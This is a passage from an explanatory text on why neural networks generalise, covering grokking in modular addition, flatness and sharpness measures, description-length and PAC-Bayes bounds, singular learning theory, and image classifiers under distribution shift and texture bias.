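Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a grokked network computes. Theirs was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. In this arithmetic, 60 + 70 = 130 becomes 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. For 60 + 70, the calculation goes as follows:

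1. Turn each number into an angle. One of the network's five main frequencies is 14, meaning that the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle 14 times and each step is 14 × 360° / 113 ≈ 44.6°. Ignoring full turns, 60 becomes 156.1° and 70 becomes 242.1°. The network represents these by their cosines (−0.914 and −0.468) and sines (0.405 and −0.884).
2. Add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry. The first is cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786. The second is sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*, which gives −0.189 + 0.808 = 0.619. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°.
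3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 38.2°. The number 17 has exactly this angle, so it gets the highest possible score of 1. The number 18 is one step further round and gets 0.71.
4. Repeat this with the other four frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52) and add the scores. One frequency isn't enough, because 25 happens to lie at 35.0° and scores 0.998, almost as much as 17. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 17 scores 5 and 25 only about 1.4.

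The wrapping needs no separate step, because moving 113 places always completes a whole number of turns.

There is good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its outputs. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the output, the network's loss fell by 70%, whereas removing any one of the five increased the loss significantly.

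A person would add 60 and 70 and subtract 113. The two methods give the same answer for every pair, so even perfect accuracy on every possible input does not show whether a network uses the one people have in mind. With either method, the network generalises as intended in the sense used here, because the designers wanted the right sums.

### What happens during the plateau

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its *training* examples. This would hardly affect a network that had only memorised those examples, but one that relied on rotation would do badly.

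For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. It then relied on the frequencies more and more until about pass 9,400, although its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part faded and test loss suddenly dropped. The general method had therefore developed gradually before test loss dropped. It presumably didn't show in the test results earlier because the memorised part was still adding strong wrong answers on new pairs.

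### Why the general method wins

A network that already gets every training example right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the pressure to weight decay. The full loss is

loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network's outputs get larger and so more confident, which pushes the parameters up, while weight decay pushes them down. Varma and colleagues use *circuit* for a mechanism inside the network that produces outputs, and call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large outputs with a small parameter norm. When two circuits both fit the data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other.

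In their account, grokking needs three conditions: a memorising and a general circuit both fit the training data, the general one is more efficient, and the general one is slower to learn. They tested this in a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of the circuits. The strength of each table was the product of two adjustable numbers, *u* × *v*. The gradient for *u* is proportional to *v*, and vice versa, so a table's strength grows very slowly at first if *v* starts close to zero. Grokking occurred when the general table had the slower start. When neither table had a slower start, test loss fell along with training loss, and when the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell.

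The addition network has a similar slow start. Placing the numbers at the right angles and combining those angles in later layers are each of little use without the other, whereas a memorising circuit can improve one example at a time.

### How much data the general method needs

The general circuit already gives the right answer for any new example, so its norm need not grow with the training set, whereas the memorising circuit has to store each new example. If, hypothetically, memorising added one unit of norm penalty per example and the general circuit had a fixed penalty of 1,000 units, memorising would have the lower penalty with 500 examples and the general circuit would have it with 3,000. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient the *critical dataset size*.

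This led them to predict, and then observe, two effects that nobody had reported. When a network that has already grokked is trained further on far fewer examples than the critical size, it goes back to memorising and its test accuracy collapses, which they call *ungrokking*. The general method still fits every remaining example, so the network loses it only because memorising so few examples takes smaller weights. Near the critical size, training can end in a mixture of the memorising and general circuits. In one such run, test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but levelled off at 83%.

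Grokking therefore happens only within a limited range of training set sizes. If the training set is too small, the network never comes to rely on the general circuit, and Nanda and colleagues found that the delay before generalisation disappeared when they made the training set large enough.

### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues originally observed grokking in a million-step run without weight decay, so weight decay is not essential. However, Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, *Grokking Can Be Steered* and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (all 2026) varied the strength of weight decay on similar tasks.

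| Study | Task | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* | Addition and multiplication together | No run grokked | About 13,000 steps at strength 1.0, about 98,000 at 0.1 |
| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | Addition modulo 31 | 0 of 5 runs in 15,000 passes | Every run at moderate strengths |
| *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* | Addition modulo 10 | 20% of runs | 90% of runs at strength 0.1, none at 1.0 |

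Grokking can occur without weight decay, but much less reliably. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time, since the original run took almost a million steps. Too much weight decay stops the network from learning, and the best amount varies enormously. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a transformer needed 5,000 times as much weight decay as a fully connected network trained by a different method.

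Generalisation reached without weight decay may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that grokked without weight decay and then lost its ability to generalise as training continued. With a little weight decay, its test accuracy stayed high.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives a different reason why weight decay helps. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its outputs, without changing any answer. Eventually the numbers become so large that rounding errors stop the network from learning. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by preventing that scaling, so that training can continue. This resembles Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD stalls early when the starting weights make the outputs too large. It also explains how networks can grok without weight decay, provided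 something else keeps training going. The account is compatible with Varma and colleagues', which concerns which solution the network moves towards rather than what keeps it changing. But Varma and colleagues' account alone doesn't cover the runs that grok with no penalty on the norm.

### Grokking in language models

Pretraining stops well short of fitting every example, so it lacks the long period of further training in which grokking occurs. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. For each pair, they identified the short phrase that shows the contrast and checked whether it occurred in the text the model trained on during a given period. They treated pairs whose phrase had occurred as stand-ins for training examples, and the rest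 as stand-ins for held-out ones.

On all five grammatical phenomena in the study, the models generalised to the unseen phrases only after a delay. This suggests that models can learn a grammatical rule after they become familiar with particular phrases. The paper's title describes this as an analogue of grokking. Nanda and colleagues recovered both a general circuit and a memorising one for addition, but nobody has done so for these models.

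### Why the order differs

The photographs and the arithmetic tables differ in how much a half-learned solution reduces the error. Average colours alone predict a photograph's class better than chance, so a small change to the weights reduces the error on thousands of images at once, whereas fitting a random label improves only one example. The pattern the photographs share is therefore both simple and easy to learn.

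In a table of addition modulo 113, every answer appears exactly once in each row and each column. Knowing one of the two numbers therefore does not help predict the sum, so the simplest statistics, which networks normally learn first, are useless. The network can reduce its error right away by memorising pairs. The rotation method is more efficient once complete, but it is harder to learn because several parts must develop together.

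The solution isn't simple by every measure. With frequency 52, neighbouring numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so the network's outputs swing back and forth about as fast as they can. If the inputs were positions on a line, the solution would be very complex by Rahaman and colleagues' measure. But for a network that receives each number as an unrelated symbol, the order of the numbers has no meaning, so the swings add no complexity.

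The starting weights also affect which solution comes first. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they did this by controlling the overall size of the starting weights. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only when the weights are of intermediate size. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data almost at once, but generalises only after the weights have shrunk. Since the same data and architecture can give either order, the order can't depend on the solutions alone.

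The order in which solutions are learned affects when to stop training. When some labels were random, Arpit and colleagues' networks performed best early in training, before they had fitted those labels. On the arithmetic tables, stopping after held-out accuracy had been flat for a long time would have left a network with memorised answers, even though the general method was already forming.

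## Predicting test error from flatness, compression and volume

For large networks, researchers calculate numbers that are supposed to track simplicity and check whether they predict test error. They do this because nobody can list every function that a large image classifier might have learned, or write out its method in full, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, call such a number a *complexity measure*. It may depend on the trained network, the training method and the training data, but not on held-out examples. A good one is low when the *generalisation gap*, the difference between test error and training error, is small. Researchers can measure the gap directly on held-out data, but they predict it from complexity measures to learn what makes it small.

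### Flat and sharp minima

Training moves the parameters towards a *minimum*, a setting from which no small change lowers the loss. A minimum is *flat* if the loss stays low in a wide region around it, and *sharp* if the loss rises within a short distance. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) proposed that flat minima generalise better. The usual argument is that a network at a flat minimum has a shorter description, because its parameters can be specified less precisely. If a parameter between 0 and 1 can lie anywhere in an interval of width 0.1 without raising the loss much, about 3.3 bits are enough to specify it. If the interval is only 0.0001 wide, it takes about 13.3 bits.

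Researchers have measured flatness in several ways. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the size of the connected region in which the loss stays roughly constant. Others use the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes in the steepest direction. Keskar and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, looked for the worst nearby point. In a slightly simplified form, their measure is

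sharpness = [ max *L*(θ′) − *L*(θ) ] / [ 1 + *L*(θ) ]

where *L* is the loss, θ the trained parameters, and θ′ any setting within a fixed distance of θ. They found that it correlated with generalisation when they varied the batch size.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on MNIST, both with SGD and with a *quasi-Newton* method, which also uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. The quasi-Newton solutions had considerably lower training loss and lay in deeper, more isolated minima, but generalised less well. With early stopping, the two methods did about equally well on test data. The quasi-Newton solutions differed from SGD's in both their training loss and the loss landscape around them, so the comparison can't show which difference hurt generalisation.

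### Making a network sharper without changing it

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a basic objection to measuring flatness in parameter space. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Therefore, multiplying all the weights leading into a hidden layer by 100 and dividing all the weights leading out of it by 100 does not change the network's outputs.

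The smallest example has one input *x*, one hidden unit and two weights:

output = θ₂ × ReLU(θ₁*x*)

Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, so the loss is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)² for positive weights. Both networks below fit this example perfectly and agree on every other input.

| Network | θ₁ | θ₂ | Output for *x* = 1 | Largest curvature, 2(θ₁² + θ₂²) | Loss after adding 0.01 to θ₂ |
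|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Rescaled | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 |

The rescaled network is 5,000 times as sharp as the original by one measure, but has the same error on any test set. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum where it isn't zero.

Measuring the size of the low-loss region doesn't help, because it is infinite. In the example, the region is a band around the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. The band is narrower between θ₁ = 10 and θ₁ = 100 than between 1 and 10, but it is also ten times as long, so the two stretches have the same area. Every further tenfold stretch also has that area, which makes the total infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region is infinite for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks in general, so all their minima count as equally flat by this measure.

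Despite the objection, the minima that SGD reaches in practice may still be flatter when they generalise better. But raw flatness depends partly on a choice of scale that doesn't affect predictions, so it can't be what causes good generalisation. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes removing this dependence by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature along θ₂ alone is 2θ₁², which is 2 for the original network and 20,000 for the rescaled one. Multiplying by θ₂² gives 2 for both.

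### Ranking thousands of networks

Most early studies of complexity measures compared only a few networks. Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings, such as depth, width, batch size and dropout, with three choices for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They trained each one to the same low training loss so that differences in that loss could not predict the gap between training and test error. Including repetitions and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks, which they used to test over 40 measures.

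Each measure's score is a *rank correlation* between complexity and the generalisation gap. A pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher complexity also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The score is the average over all pairs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A second score averages the same correlation, calculated within groups of networks that differed in only one setting.

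| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time, averaged | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each parameter's size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| Path norm (adds up weights along routes through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Average-case sharpness | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | −0.076 |
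| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 |
| Spectral bound (based on how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |

The sharpness measures did best overall. The best of them scored 0.484, which means it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. This is slightly better than the 0.438 that would come from ranking networks by their true gaps plus a random error of about five percentage points.

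The middle columns show why the score for all pairs can mislead. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that depended on each network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362 on all pairs, not far below ordinary sharpness. When one setting varied at a time, it would score only 0.11, whereas sharpness scored 0.398, so sharpness carries information beyond depth.

The measures give conflicting predictions for some settings, such as depth. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps in almost every comparison. The sharpness measures and the path norm mostly predicted this, while the number of parameters and the spectral bound predicted the opposite. The spectral bound comes from a proven theorem, so a valid upper limit on the gap can still rank networks in nearly the reverse order.

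*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested how well, in the worst case, each measure predicts whether generalisation error will rise or fall, because an average can hide settings in which a measure fails badly. No measure did better than chance on this harder test. Most predicted the effect of more training data well, but all had difficulty predicting the effects of width and depth.

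Later work on larger networks further weakened the case for sharpness. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues used versions of sharpness that rescaling doesn't affect. They found a clear positive correlation in restricted cases, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one particular way of altering the images, but it disappeared when they compared all their models together. It was also much weaker for vision transformers. They advise against blanket statements such as "flatter minima generalize better", because whether this holds depends on the data, the type of network and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights.

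Even where seeking flat minima improves generalisation, flatness may not be the reason. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. In some cases, flatness provably leads to generalisation. In a second group, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do the networks found by training methods that minimise sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but the same training methods find ones that generalise well. Those methods must therefore have some further bias towards networks that generalise well.

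### Guarantees from short descriptions

The description-length argument for flatness also leads to a guarantee that doesn't involve flatness at all. If one can describe a trained network in *K* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *n* training examples,

test error ≤ training error + √( (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*) )

The proof takes four steps:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each function a binary description. Allow a function with a *K*-bit description a failure probability of δ × 2^(−*K*). If no description is the beginning of another, these allowances add up to at most δ.
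2. Take any single function. The probability that its training error is more than *t* below its test error is at most e^(−2*nt*²), by a standard result about averages.
3. Set this equal to the function's allowance and solve for *t*, which gives the square root above.
4. Add up the failure probabilities. The chance that *any* function exceeds its own limit is at most δ, so the limit also holds for whichever function training selects.

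With 50,000 images, 95% confidence and a 5,000-bit description, the square root is about 0.19, so a network with perfect training accuracy would have a test error of at most 19%. But storing the small Inception network's 1,649,402 parameters at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits, which raises the limit to about 1,900%. Such a bound is *vacuous*, since no error rate exceeds 100%. To guarantee better results than guessing on CIFAR-10, the description would have to be shorter than about 117,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per parameter.

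Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound can distinguish between true and random labels. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes almost always takes at least 166,000 bits to describe, because the labels can be recovered from it. The bound on its test error is therefore above 1, as it should be, while a network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this from a single network to a probability distribution over networks near the trained one. They replace *K* ln 2 with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much this distribution differs from one fixed before training. At a flat minimum, the distribution can be wide without raising the training error, and widening it usually reduces the divergence. Dinh and colleagues trace the rescaling problem to this link between flatness and divergence. Expressing the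 same two distributions in different parameters changes the flatness but not the divergence.

Jiang and colleagues noted in 2019 that almost all existing generalisation bounds were vacuous for deep learning, although Dziugaite and Roy had obtained a useful one in 2017 by optimising a probability distribution over the network's weights. A tighter bound doesn't necessarily rank networks more accurately by how well they generalise. Worst-case sharpness always gives a looser bound than average-case sharpness, but it predicted the gap between training and test error more accurately.

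### Bounds for language models

Informative bounds of this kind are easier to get for language models because they have so much training data. Putting the earlier figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model (6.5 trillion bits and 15.6 trillion tokens) into the formula gives a gap of at most about 0.38 without compression. The calculation isn't a valid guarantee, because the formula assumes independent examples and the tokens in a document depend on one another.

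Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by treating whole documents as the examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so they had to compress the models heavily, which they did by restricting training to a small number of adjustable directions. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 849 million parameters, and the bounds were better for larger models. The guarantees apply to the compressed models, which predict text less well than models trained without the restriction.

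In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi and colleagues (2025) derived a generalisation bound using a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. The bound depends on the number of parameters per training token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored with fewer bits. When developers divide their computing budget optimally between model size and data, the number of parameters per token stays constant and the other two quantities fall as models grow, so the bound tightens.

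These results make it hard to argue that language models only repeat their training text. But they bound only the average error in predicting more text from the same source, so a model within these bounds could still respond to a user's request in a way nobody wanted.

### The local learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how the size of a low-loss region changes as one demands a lower loss. Near a minimum, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value behaves roughly like

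volume ≈ *c* × ε^λ

where λ is the *local learning coefficient* and *c* is a constant. Take a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², the region is a disc, and making ε 100 times smaller reduces its area by a factor of 100, so λ = 1. If the loss is *a*² and *b* has no effect, the region is a strip. Its width shrinks by a factor of only 10, so λ = ½. Unused parameters therefore lower λ.

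Rescaling a network changes *c* but not λ, so this measure avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection to curvature. In the two-weight example, λ is ½ for both networks.

The theory's central result is about Bayesian learners. With *n* examples, the posterior probability of a region is roughly proportional to e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−λ), where *L* is its lowest loss. If two regions fit equally well and have coefficients of 10 and 12, then with 50,000 examples the first is favoured by a factor of about 50,000², or 2.5 billion, apart from constants. The expected error on new data is roughly

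*L*₀ + (λ + ν) / *n*

where *L*₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν measures how much the loss fluctuates between parameter settings drawn from the posterior. A low λ thus goes with a small gap, once there is enough data.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that this doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, because a low λ need not correspond to a simple function. For example, suppose one parameter of a model acts as a switch. When it is positive, the model outputs a fixed, very wiggly curve, and the other parameters have no effect. When it is negative, two other parameters set the slope and height of a straight line. The wiggly curve has λ = 0, because no parameter needs a precise value, while any particular line has λ = 1. If both fit the data, a Bayesian learner will favour the wiggly curve as the data accumulate.

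The functions a learner favours depend on which function each parameter setting produces and how likely each setting is before training. The essay criticises the theory's general theorems for specifying neither. More data would eventually rule out the wrong curve, but classical statistics already explains generalisation with unlimited data.

In the discussion below the essay, the mathematician Daniel Murfet largely accepts this. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how an overparameterised model *can* generalise, but doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The formula does reduce this second question to why networks have low λ and ν on such data. The essay's author also expects low λ to go with simplicity in real networks, but treats this as an extra assumption that needs its own evidence. The Boolean experiments provide some for small networks.

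### Estimating volume directly

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, describes a way to estimate the volume itself. To keep it finite, they weight parameter settings by a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve. They define the region by the network's behaviour:

1. Start from the trained parameters and choose a random direction.
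2. Move in that direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, and record the distance *r*.
3. Count this direction's contribution as proportional to *r*^*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters, and adjust for the weighting.
4. Average over many directions.

The third step is the difficult one. With a million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the volume, so a few rare directions account for almost all of it and a random sample will miss them. Scherlis and Belrose use gradient information from training to look for the longer directions, which improves the estimate, although it may still be too low.

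As with the Boolean functions, a probability of 2^(−*K*) corresponds to a description of about *K* bits, so a volume estimate is also an estimate of description length. Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks occupied smaller volumes, in line with the volume hypothesis. But volume also shrank as language models trained and their predictions improved, and the better MNIST solutions in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* had smaller volumes. A small volume indicates that a network has learned a lot of information from its training data, which may be a general pattern or memorised answers.

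### Recovering the hidden penalty

Many theories describe the bias of a training method as an *implicit* penalty, as if the method were minimising the loss plus an extra, unstated term. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to work out that term from the trained network. If the final parameters minimise the sum of the loss and the penalty, the slopes of the two cancel there, so the slope of the penalty is equal and opposite to the slope of the loss.

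Suppose a model has one weight *w* and loss (*w* − 3)², and training stops at *w* = 2. The slope of the loss there is −2. A penalty of λ*w*², where λ is the penalty's strength, has a slope of 4λ at the same point. The two slopes cancel when λ = 0.5, so minimising (*w* − 3)² + 0.5*w*² also gives *w* = 2.

The method recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added to ReLU networks, most accurately when the penalties were moderate. It also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression. It worked much less well for dropout on MNIST. Theory for linear models suggests that dropout acts like a penalty on large weights, but the best-fitting penalty of this kind explained only a small part of the remaining slope. When they retrained with the fitted penalty instead of dropout, test performance didn't match the original.

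The method needs a component of training that one can remove and replace, so it doesn't apply easily to the architecture as a whole. It also needs the slope to be nonzero at the end of training. In the overparameterised linear models from the random-label study, SGD favours the smallest-norm solution but fits the data exactly, so the final slope is zero and the estimated penalty would be too.

### Measuring the function instead of the parameters

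Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, avoid the rescaling problem by looking only at a network's outputs. They blend one image gradually into another, record how the output changes along the way, and fit a polynomial to the resulting curve. Its *effective degree* is

effective degree = Σ |*c*ₖ| × *k*

where *c*ₖ is the coefficient of the polynomial's degree-*k* component. They average this over many pairs of images. A curve with coefficients of 0.4 for degree 1 and 0.1 for degree 3 has an effective degree of 0.7. Swapping the two coefficients makes the curve wigglier and raises its effective degree to 1.3.

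Among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings, effective degree tracked the generalisation gap more closely than sharpness or parameter norm. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Among versions of it trained further on ImageNet, a higher effective degree went with a larger gap, but higher sharpness went with a smaller one. The researchers reported the best result from several variants of effective degree and of sharpness, which probably makes both measures look more predictive than they are.

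Effective degree also tracked grokking on a table of division modulo 97. It rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where error on held-out entries dropped, and then fell, whereas the parameter norm rose throughout.

Penalising effective degree in the loss is a stronger test than correlation, though the penalty may have other effects. On CIFAR-10, it raised a small vision transformer's test accuracy from 87.80% to 90.82%, while a method that minimises sharpness reached only 87.85%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers blended random noise instead of real images, so it matters that the network is simple on inputs like those it will meet. The penalty also helped under some distribution shifts. It raised the average accuracy of the more accurate of two CLIP models from 53.69% to 55.29% on five altered versions of the ImageNet task.

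The penalty made no difference on collages like those of Teney and colleagues, in which either half predicts the label. Here one half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other was a photograph of a car or a truck. With or without the penalty, the network scored over 99.8% on new collages of the same kind. In both cases, accuracy fell to about 48%, roughly chance, when the researchers randomised the digits, but randomising the photographs had no effect.

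The formulas for effective degree, sharpness, description length and volume don't take into account which half of the collage people meant the network to use. On ordinary test collages, a network relying on the vehicles could do as well as one relying on the digits, and the bounds would apply to both. The network using the digits would probably have the lower effective degree, since a 0 and a 1 are easier to tell apart than a car and a truck. If people wanted a vehicle classifier, ranking the networks by effective degree would then put the wrong one first.

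## Image classifiers and game agents when several rules fit the data

Researchers designed the collages so that two rules would fit them. Ordinary photographs are not designed that way, so networks might usually learn the intended rule from them. One way to check is to test existing classifiers on new photographs, including some that differ from the training set in a known way.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

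For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, often adjusting their methods to score better on them. The high scores might therefore have depended on those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the procedures used for the originals. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same collection as the originals, and 10,000 new ImageNet images from Flickr.

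| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best classifier | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet, best classifier | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the two scores were related roughly as follows:

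new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 percentage points

For each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images, classifiers gained about 1.7 points on the new ones, and 1.11 points in the case of ImageNet. The progress seems to have been real, because if years of adjustment had mainly fitted classifiers to the old test images, later classifiers would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

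Accuracy probably dropped because the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, paid workers selected the candidate images that showed a given class. When Recht and colleagues chose new images that workers selected about as often as the originals, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they used only the images that workers selected most often, it rose by 2.1 points, although the labels in both sets were correct. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, although networks did worse on them.

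Much of the ImageNet drop may also come from measurement error. As few as ten workers rated each image, so an unclear image could get a high rating by chance. If the new candidates include more unclear images than the original test set, then selecting new images to match the original ratings lets in more images whose ratings were too high by chance. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this kind of bias and estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points (give or take 1.5) remained unexplained.

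### Accuracy before and after a distribution shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied larger differences between training and test images. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers of many kinds and measured each one's accuracy on held-out images from the training source and on images from a different source. They then fitted a straight line to the pairs of scores. R² is the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

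| Training images | Shifted test images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images chosen in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, taken from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst-performing region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |
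| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

In most cases, a classifier's accuracy before a distribution shift predicts its accuracy afterwards very precisely. Training for longer, using more data or resizing the network changed both accuracies, but not the linear relationship between them.

The scores fall on a line when plotted on a *probit* scale, which converts each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points. Suppose a shift reduces the distance between the clouds to 70% of its original value and also pushes them both in a random direction. With many dimensions, the push is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction a classifier uses, so it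 barely affects accuracy. Every linear classifier's probit score then falls to about 70% of its old value. An accuracy of 97.7% drops to 91.9%, and 84.1% drops to 75.8%.

This result supports using accuracy on held-out images to choose a classifier. It is weaker evidence about whether the classifier learned the intended rule, because much older methods lie on the same lines as deep networks. One of them gives each picture the label of the most similar training pictures, which is not really what people mean by recognising a ship. The model also assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift, the line can disappear. A test that separates the intended rule from a shortcut, such as moving the stars and moons to new corners, uses a shift chosen in this way.

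Such shifts also occur without anyone choosing them. One of the datasets consists of tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, and its shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training samples. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Networks with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one, and their accuracy before the shift did not predict which would fail. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when networks memorise wrong labels and the data contain irrelevant features, the networks that are more accurate before a shift can be less accurate than the others after it.

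### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 test images by combining the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only objects and textures that four standard networks had classified correctly before they were combined. They showed people each image for 0.3 seconds and asked them to pick one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

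The table gives the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Who or what classified the images | Shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 81% |

All four networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified images by texture more often than by shape. Learning ImageNet's labels required little use of shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, put the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

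To make texture useless, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. When trained and tested on these images, the small-patch network reached 10.0% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. Training on them also raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 22% to 81%. The architecture was therefore capable of learning to use shape.

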